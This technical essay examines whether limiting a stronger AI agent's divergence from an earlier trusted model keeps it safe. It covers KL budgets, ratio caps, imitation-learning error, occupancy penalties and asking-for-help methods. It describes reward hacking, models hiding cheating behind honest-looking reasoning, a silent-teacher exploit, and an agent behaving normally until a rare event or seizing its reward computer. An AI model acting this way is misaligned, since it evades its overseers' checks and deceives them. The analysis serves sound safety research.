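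A KL penalty on each token has a related weakness. As mentioned earlier, it seems to shape a model's sentences more than its long-term plans, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose the stronger model writes a 500-token email in a strange style that adds 0.5 nats of KL divergence per token, or 250 nats in total. Switching to a plan that the earlier model would have chosen once in 1,000 times adds only 6.9 nats. After the switch, the stronger model can write exactly what the earlier model would have written at that point, without adding any more. A penalty strong enough to prevent strange prose can therefore be far too weak to prevent a strange plan.

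### How small errors compound

A stronger model can also drift into new situations without planning to. Researchers who train agents to imitate an expert call this compounding error.

Suppose the company replays last year's tasks and finds that the stronger model would have chosen differently from the earlier model at one step in 1,000. The replay tests the stronger model only in situations the earlier model reached. In live use, the first different choice may lead to a situation where nobody has measured how often the two models differ. In the worst case, they differ at every step from then on.

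Let $e$ be the chance of a first error at each step and $T$ the number of steps. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$, and it can spoil the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. When $eT$ is small, the expected number of spoiled steps can be about $eT^2/2$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this argument to explain Ross and Bagnell's earlier proof that the loss can be of order $eT^2$.

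In the worst case, an error spoils its own step and every later one. With an error rate of one in 1,000 steps, a 20-step task then has about 0.2 spoiled steps on average and a 200-step task has about 19, so making the task ten times longer spoils about 90 times as many steps. If each error affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.02 and 0.2.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts for a while, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner then trains on all the answers collected so far, and the process repeats. In a kart-racing game, a learner trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from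 mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner no longer fell off the track.

DAgger's guarantee depends on whether the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. The expected cost grows as $uTe$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If a kart drifts toward the edge, the expert can steer it back, so $u$ is small. If an office agent pays a thief, the expert may be unable to get the money back, so $u$ can be as large as the cost of failing the whole task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions, no method can avoid the quadratic growth, even if the learner can consult the expert during training.

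Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which plain imitation avoids it too. The learner has to train by maximizing the logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's actions, which is how language models already train. As with the ratio cap, the problem goes away when one measures whole trajectories, so the proof uses the chance that the two policies differ anywhere in a task instead of the error rate at each step. If that chance is 1%, the learner loses at most 1% of the highest possible score, however long the task is. The chance is the same on the expert's path as on the learner's, because the two paths are identical until the first difference.

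This does not contradict the $eT^2$ bound, since a small error at each step can still mean a large chance of an error somewhere in the task. Foster and colleagues showed that the whole-task error need not grow with the task's length if the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every step. Their best results also require an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert acts partly at random, as a language model usually does, the number of demonstrations needed may still grow with the square of $T$ in the worst case.

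Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped the first condition, that the learner can fully represent the expert. Without it, errors can again grow with the length of the text when the learner is trained token by token. Methods that avoid this exist in theory but take too much computation. This is probably a bigger problem for the earlier, smaller model, which learned from people, than for a stronger model, which only has to copy the earlier one.

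Robots face a harder version of the problem. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a system that recovers from disturbances by itself, if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. An office agent chooses from a finite list of tokens, so this result does not apply to it.

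Experiments with software agents show this drift. Lauffer and colleagues compared two models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert they had learned to imitate. They turned the history of each run into a list of numbers and measured how far the two models' histories were from the expert's at each turn. The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Histories from different runs of the expert stayed close to one another throughout.

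*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the KL divergence per token between a 4-billion-parameter student and a larger teacher, in situations the student had reached. With plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With a version of DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The DAgger student fixed 27.3% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, compared with 22.9% for plain imitation.

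Even 0.10 per token is large compared with the 10 or 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues allowed for a whole conversation. Divergence adds up over tokens, so if these figures are in nats, a student trained only to copy its teacher would use up 20 nats in about 200 tokens. A stronger model could probably copy an earlier, smaller one more closely than these students copied a larger teacher, but a KL budget for a long task still has to be either very large or very restrictive.

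### Limiting the situations a model reaches

The occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues discourages a policy from reaching different situations than the trusted policy does, and not just from acting differently in them. A policy's occupancy measure gives every pair of a situation $s$ and an action $a$ the weight

$$(1-\gamma)\left(p_0 + \gamma\, p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \cdots\right).$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the agent is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ makes later steps count less, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. The preferred penalty grows with the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's occupancy measure and the trusted policy's.

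The theorem behind this penalty assumes a flawed score that has a correlation of $r$ with the true value of what the agent does, in the situations the trusted policy reaches. If the new policy raises the score by $g$ standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the two occupancy measures, then the true value rises by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

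standard deviations. For example, with a correlation of 0.8, a gain in score of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, the true value rises by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If the same gain in score took a divergence of 4, the true value could fall by 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

They tested the idea in four simulated worlds and on a chatbot. In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars earned a score for the average speed of all vehicles, while the true goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, the cars blocked a highway on-ramp, so traffic on the highway moved fast while the cars on the ramp stayed stuck. In the pandemic simulation, a policy set the level of lockdown, and its score left out the political damage some decisions would cause. The third simulation was the insulin test described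 earlier. In the fourth, a robot had to water tomatoes but also earned points for standing in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes look watered.

The table shows how well the policies did on the true goal. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | No penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on the true goal |
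|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The best occupancy penalty beat the best penalty on actions in all four simulations, though only narrowly in traffic. But in the pandemic simulation it achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true goal did. The researchers also picked the best strength for each penalty by looking at the true goal, which a company could not do if it had only the flawed score. Occupancy penalties worked well over a wider range of strengths than action penalties, so a company would be more likely to choose a good strength.

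Applying this to an office agent requires defining a situation. If a situation is the agent's entire history, none occurs twice in a task, and the ratio between the two occupancy measures equals the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the trajectory so far. The penalty then limits whole trajectories on average. If a situation is a simpler set of features, such as the agent's access rights and the balance of each account, the penalty can treat different action sequences alike if they lead to the same situation. But someone has to choose those features in advance, and the penalty misses any harm they don't capture.

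In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the original method's worst-case guarantee weak. They instead train the policy to do well on whichever true goal it would do worst on, among the goals that have the assumed correlation with the score. Across five test environments, their policies had better worst-case results than policies trained with the original method.

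Neither method gives any guarantee in situations the trusted policy never reaches. The correlation between score and true value doesn't apply there, and Liu and colleagues note that the true value could be arbitrarily bad. Both theorems therefore require the new policy to avoid these situations. The stronger model can do that if only its own actions could lead to them, but it can't prevent a new kind of forged email from arriving in its inbox. The earlier model would have received the same email, so the limit then depends on what the earlier model does in an unprecedented situation, which Cohen and colleagues' theorem addresses.

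## The case that the rule fails in unprecedented situations

When an email is unlike anything the earlier model has handled, that model still gives every possible reply a probability, and the rule still uses those probabilities as its limit. Cohen and colleagues argue in a paper from the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence that the limit then restrains the stronger model very little. They studied a KL budget measured from a model trained to imitate trusted people.

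### What an ideal imitator does in a new situation

The argument concerns an idealized learner called a Bayesian imitator, which weighs many hypotheses about how the trusted person behaves. Each hypothesis $\nu$ is a program that gives a probability to every action after every history, and it starts with a weight $w(\nu)$. As the imitator watches the person act, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what the person did, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its own probability for the next action $a$ after history $x$ is the weighted average

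$$\xi(a \mid x) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid x)\, \nu(a \mid x).$$

Each hypothesis's starting weight depends on its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. A hypothesis with a description length of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. If the hypotheses include everything a computer could calculate, this is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of the most careful and open-minded learner possible.

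Suppose a clerk has refused 50,000 times to change a supplier's bank details based only on an email. If a hypothesis gave her a 1% chance of agreeing each time, each refusal multiplied its weight by 0.99, and almost none is left. But the hypothesis "she refuses until the year is 2027, then agrees" has predicted every refusal perfectly, so it has lost no weight relative to the simpler hypothesis that she always refuses. It starts with less weight only because it takes a few more bits to write down.

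Cohen and colleagues build their case in four steps:

1. In a new situation, the imitator has to give some probability to actions the person would never take, because it has seen nothing that rules them out.
2. A model that maximizes a score can look for those actions and make them far more likely.
3. Policies that earn nearly the highest possible score are short to describe. "Do whatever makes this number largest" takes little code, however intricate the resulting behavior. A program that acts like a particular clerk has to include her habits.
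4. Simple behaviors keep the most leftover probability, because the imitator favors short programs.

The third step matters because Cohen and colleagues assume that scores are imperfect and that near-maximal scores are a bad sign. An agent whose score is a number stored on a computer might get the highest score by taking control of that computer and keeping people away from it. If so, the leftover probability favors the behavior the limit was supposed to prevent.

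### The theorem and its proof

Let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time, $U$ the score, and $v$ any target below the best expected score the agent could achieve. (The imitator's own predictions of the world supply the expectations.) Cohen and colleagues proved that some policy $\pi$ beats the target with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

$$\Delta \ln 2 \text{ nats}, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(x)) + d.$$

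Here $K$ is description length in bits, and $d$ is a constant that covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. The term $K(v\,\xi(x))$ is harder to interpret. It is the length of the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and one can often shorten it by choosing a target that makes the product a simple number. (The published theorem gives a slightly looser constant than its proof does.)

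The formula leaves out how trustworthy the person was and how long the agent will keep acting. The budget covers the agent's whole remaining life.

The proof takes each hypothesis $\nu$ and constructs a twin. The twin behaves exactly like $\nu$ until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy that beats the target and follows it. Writing the twin takes at most $\Delta$ more bits, so it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. Before $E$, the two give the same probability to everything, and no amount of evidence can change the ratio of their weights. When $E$ happens, the twins together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and they all predict the same score-seeking policy $\pi^*$. For every sequence of actions, therefore,

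$$\xi(\text{actions}) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\, \pi^*(\text{actions}).$$

So no sequence is more than $2^\Delta$ times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the imitator. The logarithm of that ratio is at most $\Delta \ln 2$, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the twins would hold about a millionth of the weight, and switching to $\pi^*$ would use up at most 13.9 nats, mostly at the start. After a few unusual actions, the imitator shifts its weight to the twins, which had predicted them, and from then on it assigns high probability to the score-seeking behavior.

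The inequality holds for each sequence, so it also applies to a ratio cap. With $\Delta$ at 20 bits, a cap of 100 lets the stronger model follow $\pi^*$ in roughly one case in 10,000, whereas a budget of 14 nats lets it do so every time. A cap still limits the increase, but the probability it multiplies depends on the length of a program, and a more trustworthy person would not lower that probability.

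### Why more training data barely helps

A longer record makes the imitator a safer standard mainly in familiar situations, where every refusal lowers its estimate that the clerk will agree. In unprecedented situations, a longer record raises only the $K(E)$ part of the bound. It does so because the simplest events have already happened, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your past month with the simplest one in your second month of life.

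They proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "this is step $T$", which can happen only once. Describing a typical number $T$ takes about $\log_2 T$ bits, so even if every number were typical, doubling the record would add only about one bit, or 0.7 nats, to the safe budget. Some large numbers, such as ten to the power of a billion, have much shorter descriptions, and there is always another such number further on.

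But no office agent will reach step ten to the power of a billion, so the result doesn't show that a simple new event will arrive soon. For that, Cohen and colleagues offer the less formal evidence of self-driving cars, which keep running into unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An office agent will likewise encounter a new year every January and, sooner or later, its first invoice for more than a million dollars.

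A stronger model could also wait for such an event. Acting exactly like the imitator adds no KL divergence, so the model would still have its whole budget when the event came, and anyone watching it before then would see nothing unusual.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

A separate result can be shown without any theory of programs. Suppose a clerk never takes bribes, and a model trained to imitate her gives bribe-taking a probability of 1 in 1,000. The KL divergence from the clerk to the imitator is $-\ln 0.999$, or about 0.001 nats, so the imitation is nearly perfect by the measure that training minimizes. If a stronger model also takes bribes 1 time in 1,000, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the clerk is infinite because she never takes them.

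Cohen and colleagues proved that this can happen however small the first two divergences are. Training penalizes an imitator heavily for giving a low probability to something people did, but hardly at all for leaving a little probability on things they never do. A score-maximizing model that starts from the imitator can exploit this, since it may need only one of those leftover actions to get a high score.

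### The silent teacher

To see whether a real language model leaves this kind of opening, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written chat. Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text, played the student and served as the base policy from which they measured the teacher's KL divergence. After each student reply, the teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on a smaller model's rating of how positive the reply was. Each chat ended after 256 tokens.

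The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not make it work. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They then built the limit into the agent itself, giving it a budget of 10 or 20 nats per chat.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which made the student silent too. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 points, and because it took up hardly any tokens, many could fit into one chat. The teacher used much of its budget establishing the silence in the first few turns, then very little maintaining it. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which used budget only once and made room for more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher could not fully enforce the silence, but it used nearly the whole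 budget trying and partly succeeded.

Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to a student. If they are right, then, as with the bribe, the agent's behavior differed more from that of the people who wrote Mixtral's training text than from Mixtral's own.

They then doubled the chats to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence available per token. Even so, the teacher's silent turns were about as frequent as before under the budget of 10 nats. Under the budget of 20, they became more frequent because more of the chat came after the switch.

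GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, and the teacher with less room to optimize usually won:

| Pair | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a rude teacher is far from a catastrophe. The experiment supports the claims that imitators assign some probability to simple, inhuman behavior and that optimization finds it. Silence probably earned the most points available, but it would be a simple behavior even if it hadn't, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-seeking itself is simple enough to benefit.

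It also tested only KL budgets. If Mixtral fell into lasting silence in one chat in 22,000, a ratio cap of 100 would have allowed this in at most one chat in 220, so the teacher would have behaved normally nearly all the time.

### What a small probability means for an earlier model

Unlike someone who trains an imitator of trusted people, the company in the office example doesn't have to estimate the trusted policy, because the earlier model is that policy and software can read its probabilities exactly. So the gap in the bribe example between the standard and what it stands for seems to be gone.

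I think... 

is how a careful clerk might begin her answer about a case she had never seen, and her colleagues would know to check it. The earlier model's probabilities carry no such warning. A figure of 1 in 1,000 looks the same whether it comes from a kind of email the model has handled thousands of times or from one it has never met.

In the familiar case, the company can compare the earlier model's probability for an action with a record. It has seen roughly how often that model changes bank details on the spot, and what happened afterwards. In the unprecedented case, the company has only the probability, which is a by-product of training on other things. Training adjusted the model's parameters until it gave suitable probabilities to the text in its training data, and the same parameters also determine its probabilities for every other input. Nobody compared those other probabilities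 with what would be safe, so neither a low nor a high one is evidence of whether an action is dangerous.

Suppose an AI agent claiming to act for the tax authority makes an unprecedented request for access to the payroll. The earlier model forwards the request to a clerk 70% of the time, asks for proof of identity 28% of the time and grants access 2% of the time. Under a cap of 10, the stronger model can be at most ten times as likely as the earlier model to give any response, so it may grant access up to 20% of the time. If the earlier model were so unsure that it divided its probability evenly among ten responses, the same cap would let the stronger model choose any one of them every time. The rule therefore restricts the stronger model less when the earlier model is uncertain, and a model is often most uncertain in the situations where it has been tested least.

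An earlier model can also be confident and wrong, like the game-playing agent that ran past the coin to the wall. If it grants the fake tax agent access 99.9% of the time, a cap of 10 lets a stronger model that recognizes the fraud refuse at most 1% of the time. The rule then forces the stronger model to hand over the payroll in at least 99 cases out of 100. A KL budget of 7 nats would let it always refuse. The looser limit is safer in this case, which makes it hard to choose one setting for all situations.

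The company can invent unusual emails and read the exact probability that the earlier model gives a bad response, without waiting for a rare response to turn up in a sample. This works only for situations and responses that someone thinks of.

This doesn't mean that the earlier model is dangerous by itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. They reject, for example, the argument that an imitator might mistake human behavior for optimal behavior because optimality is a simpler idea. They answer that a model that acts like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones would be an oddly complicated explanation of the data.

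The theorem relies on hypotheses of that cumbersome kind, but the two positions are compatible. An imitator acting alone would follow such a hypothesis only in proportion to its tiny weight. The danger comes from a second system that searches for the hypothesis and raises its probability. A year of good performance by the earlier model working alone is therefore little evidence of how well it will limit a system that searches.

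It is also unclear whether an argument about imitators covers a model further trained by reinforcement learning, as an office agent's predecessor would have been. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, suggests that such training leaves much of the original imitator unchanged. The team compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on math problems. The probabilities for the next token were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. However, most of these comparisons left out the least likely tokens, so they provide little evidence about the tiny probabilities that matter most here.

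The same experiments show that changing a few tokens can redirect a model. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's text raised the original model's accuracy toward the trained model's. Replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's tokens with the original's wiped out the gains. The changes were largest on average near the start of an answer. Here the inserted tokens redirected the model toward correct solutions, but the mechanism resembles the silent teacher's early spending.

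### Later experiments on KL penalties

Several groups have since studied how models behave under a KL penalty when cheating earns reward. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) trained four open models on programming problems with known loopholes in the grading. The instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. The researchers tried three settings of the penalty, including zero, and all four models learned to cheat under most of them.

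In follow-up experiments published in June 2026, UK AISI found that the penalty changed how the cheating looked. Without a penalty, a 32-billion-parameter model called Olmo mostly mentioned the loophole in the reasoning it wrote before answering, then used it. With the penalty, in repeated runs, it wrote as if it were solving the problem honestly and then used the loophole anyway. The team's best explanation is that the penalty made the model less likely to write about cheating, because the original model rarely wrote about it, while the reward kept it cheating. Similarly, an office agent might write an ordinary-looking memo and then make a highly unusual payment, which would leave someone who relied on the memo worse off than if there were no penalty.

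The penalty in those runs was weak, at about 2–3% of the training signal, and stronger ones can work. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty cheated in up to 49.8% of cases. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but it also kept accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports a more favorable result. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a KL constraint stayed stable and used only a small KL budget. The workable budget varied with model size, so a company could not simply copy a figure that had worked for another pair of models.

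These experiments penalized a model's distance from its own starting point, and none was designed to compare familiar situations with unprecedented ones. They are decent evidence that training exploits leftover probability when doing so increases reward. The theorem implies that unprecedented situations contain more of this probability, but for real models that claim still rests mostly on theory.

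### How much weight the theorem can bear

The most obvious objection is that nobody runs Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues reply that if something goes wrong for an ideally careful reasoner, people should be wary as real systems become more careful. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, also cite recent work suggesting that neural networks succeed partly because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs, though they treat this only as a possibility.

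The size of $\Delta$ seems a more serious difficulty. Budgets of 10 and 20 nats correspond to only about 14 and 29 bits, and a search procedure, a score and an event seem very unlikely to fit into 29 bits of code. If they took 1,000 bits, the theorem would guarantee a dangerous policy only for budgets of at least 693 nats. It would not show that a budget of 20 nats permits one, and it would have negligible implications for a ratio cap of 100.

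That is less comforting than it sounds, because a task of 10,000 tokens could need a budget of about 1,000 nats at the rate the software agents drifted from their teacher. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on how many nats misbehavior requires. With Mixtral, which is not an ideal reasoner, 20 nats were enough for the teacher to become mostly silent. For real models, the number of nats a given behavior requires has to be measured, and the theorem mainly explains why it might be low.

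As with the theorem on heavy tails, training might not find the policy, and here the stronger model must also be capable enough to carry it out. This capability requirement protects weak models more than strong ones, so it is a poor defense of a rule meant for strong models.

One reader of the paper argued that if people can extrapolate from past rewards to what deserves a reward in a new situation, they should be able to extrapolate normal behavior too, so imitation has no special weakness. Another replied that goals carry over further than behavior does. Arriving somewhere safely is recognizably good even if the route involves steps that nobody has taken before. The second view seems right for the office agent, because its earlier model supplies probabilities for steps but no separate measure of which results are good.

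A third reader compared the silent teacher to the slightly altered photographs that fool image classifiers, because in both cases a search finds the one small change that matters. The reader suggested measuring normality at several scales, from single tokens up to a summary of the whole conversation. "The teacher never answered" would stand out in a summary even if each silent turn looked ordinary given the one before. But a summary can also be unusual because the work was unusually good, and someone would have to test whether the probabilities distinguish such work from failures like the teacher's silence.

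Ebtekar and Cohen measure how new a moment is by the chance that a randomly written program, reading the agent's history as it unfolds, would stop at exactly that moment. A program can stop only once, so these chances add up to less than 1 over the agent's whole life. Fewer than 1,000 moments can therefore have a chance above 1 in 1,000. No computer can calculate these chances exactly, but the limit on their sum implies that the simplest kinds of new event, where the theorem leaves the most room for misbehavior, are rare. They may be few enough that an operator who could recognize them could handle them differently from the rest of the agent's work.

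## The case for stopping or asking when the earlier model is no guide

A ratio cap limits how often the stronger model may take each action, but the probabilities must still add up to 1, so the model has to choose some response to every email. When the supposed tax agent asks for the payroll, it has to pick from responses that nobody has tested. Cohen and colleagues, whose theorem explains why a limit can be weak in such cases, think the model should instead hand the decision to a person, or do nothing if nobody is available.

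### The pessimistic imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that can ask for help. Like the Bayesian imitator, it weighs many hypotheses about how a trusted person behaves. But it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, rather than the average. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over, the imitator asks the person to choose.

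To decide which hypotheses are plausible, the imitator ranks them by their current weight. A hypothesis stays in the top set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more hypotheses and makes the imitator more cautious. The probability of action $a$ and the probability $\theta$ of asking are then

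$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid x) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} \nu(a \mid x), \qquad \theta(x) = 1 - \sum_a \nu_\alpha(a \mid x).$$

Suppose the payroll request arrives and three hypotheses fit everything the clerk has done so far.

| Hypothesis about the clerk | Weight | Passes it to her manager | Demands proof | Grants access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats it like any official letter | 0.6 | 70% | 28% | 2% |
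| Tries to please the authorities | 0.3 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Never gives strangers access | 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| *Bayesian imitator (weighted average)* | | 60% | 32.8% | 7.2% |
| *Pessimistic imitator (lowest)* | | 30% | 10% | 0% |

With $\alpha = 0.05$, all three hypotheses count, and the pessimistic imitator asks the clerk 60% of the time. A stronger model with a ratio cap of 10 could grant access up to 72% of the time if the cap applied to the Bayesian imitator's probabilities, but could never grant it if the cap applied to the pessimistic imitator's. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the third hypothesis would drop out, so the lowest probability of granting access would be 2%, and the same cap would let the stronger model grant access up to 20% of the time.

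The imitator learns from the answers it gets. If the clerk passes the next ten such requests to her manager, the third hypothesis rises to a weight of about 0.67 and the second falls out of the top set, so the imitator's chance of asking drops from 60% to 20%.

Cohen and colleagues propose this imitator as the reference policy for a KL budget. If the imitator's probability for every action is at most the clerk's, then any policy within the budget measured from the imitator is also within it measured from the clerk, because raising the denominator of each ratio can only lower the divergence. The same holds for a ratio cap, since $c$ times the imitator's probability is at most $c$ times the clerk's. This fixes the problem in the earlier bribe example, where a model stayed close to the imitator and still did something the clerk never would.

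A stronger model need not ask as often as the imitator does. In the example, a cap of 10 lets it choose freely between the manager and the demand for proof, so it never has to ask. A cap of 2 would limit those two responses to a combined 80% of the probability, so the model would have to ask the other 20% of the time. If every action had a plausible hypothesis that ruled it out, the model could only ask or stop. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving no reward for a task broken off in this way, which would encourage the model to act whenever its limit allows.

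An ordinary earlier model can't serve as this kind of reference. The company can read exactly what that model would do, but it is unsure what careful people would do, and the model's single set of probabilities doesn't show how much the plausible hypotheses about those people disagree.

### What the two guarantees cover

Both guarantees assume that one of the imitator's hypotheses describes the clerk's behavior exactly. Let $w$ be the starting weight of that hypothesis. With probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, the hypothesis never leaves the top set, so the imitator's probabilities never exceed the clerk's. For example, if $w$ is one in a million, an $\alpha$ of one in a billion makes this at least 99.9% likely. But someone has to estimate $w$ to choose $\alpha$, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general method for that. They also concede that in many real settings no hypothesis will match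 the person exactly.

The other guarantee limits how often the imitator asks. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking can't stay above any fixed level forever, but it can shrink so slowly that the requests never end. If it fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, its cubes would add up to only about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and 20,000 times in its first hundred million. The guarantee also doesn't set a date by which requests become rare. A burst of them could still come years later, which would be desirable if something new happened.

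The bound is also extremely loose. In a toy example, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had an imitator learn from an employee who picks restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million hypotheses about her choices. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which needed a recommendation. Across 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. If all hypotheses started with equal weight, the bound for this example is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The theorem proves that asking eventually becomes rare, but only the toy example gives any idea of how soon, and real employees are far more complicated than the one in the example.

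Even when both guarantees hold, the imitator doesn't act exactly like the clerk. Suppose she really does demand proof 10% of the time and never gives strangers access. The imitator itself demands proof in 10% of cases and refers another 60% to her. She demands proof in a tenth of those, which brings the total to 16%. Such differences can multiply over a long run, so the paper's bound on rare disasters is weak. It falls only with the cube of the logarithm of how rare the disaster is under the clerk. Disasters she would never cause remain impossible.

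### Asking when nothing similar has come up

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity rather than weighing hypotheses about the whole world. Its agent can ask a mentor to show what the mentor would do in the current situation. Each step has some chance of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent tries to keep the product of these chances close to the mentor's, although it never observes the chances themselves.

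The theory assumes local generalization, which means that if the mentor's action was right in one situation, taking it in a similar one adds at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations to the risk of catastrophe. The theory also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless.

Without this last condition, an agent that asks less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own right action. The agent never asks in most of these regions, so it has to guess there. Over enough steps, the small risks from wrong guesses add up until a catastrophe is almost certain.

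Under this condition, a simple method works. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step it draws one policy and checks which action that policy would take. The agent takes the action if the mentor has chosen it in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random. As the planned number of steps grows, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero.

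Useful work takes more than avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where actions have lasting effects. It compares the agent's entire run with the mentor's from the same starting point. Some older definitions of success would give an agent credit for doing its best after losing all the company's money on the first day, but this comparison would not.

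Requests become less frequent, but disappointingly slowly. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the number of requests over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps would need about 100,000 requests with $n = 2$ and more than 500,000 with $n = 10$, and describing an email would take far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues call these rates "only barely sublinear" and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. This is partly because their agent starts with no knowledge, so an office with a record of 50,000 tasks would be in a better position.

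The similarity assumption also seems weak when someone is trying to deceive the agent. A forged request to change bank details may differ from a genuine one by a single letter in the sender's address. Plaut and colleagues would reply that the two emails are very different under a suitable description of the situation, and that the agent needs only a way to detect unfamiliarity, not the description itself. But their proof requires this detection to be perfect, even when a thief is working hard to evade it.

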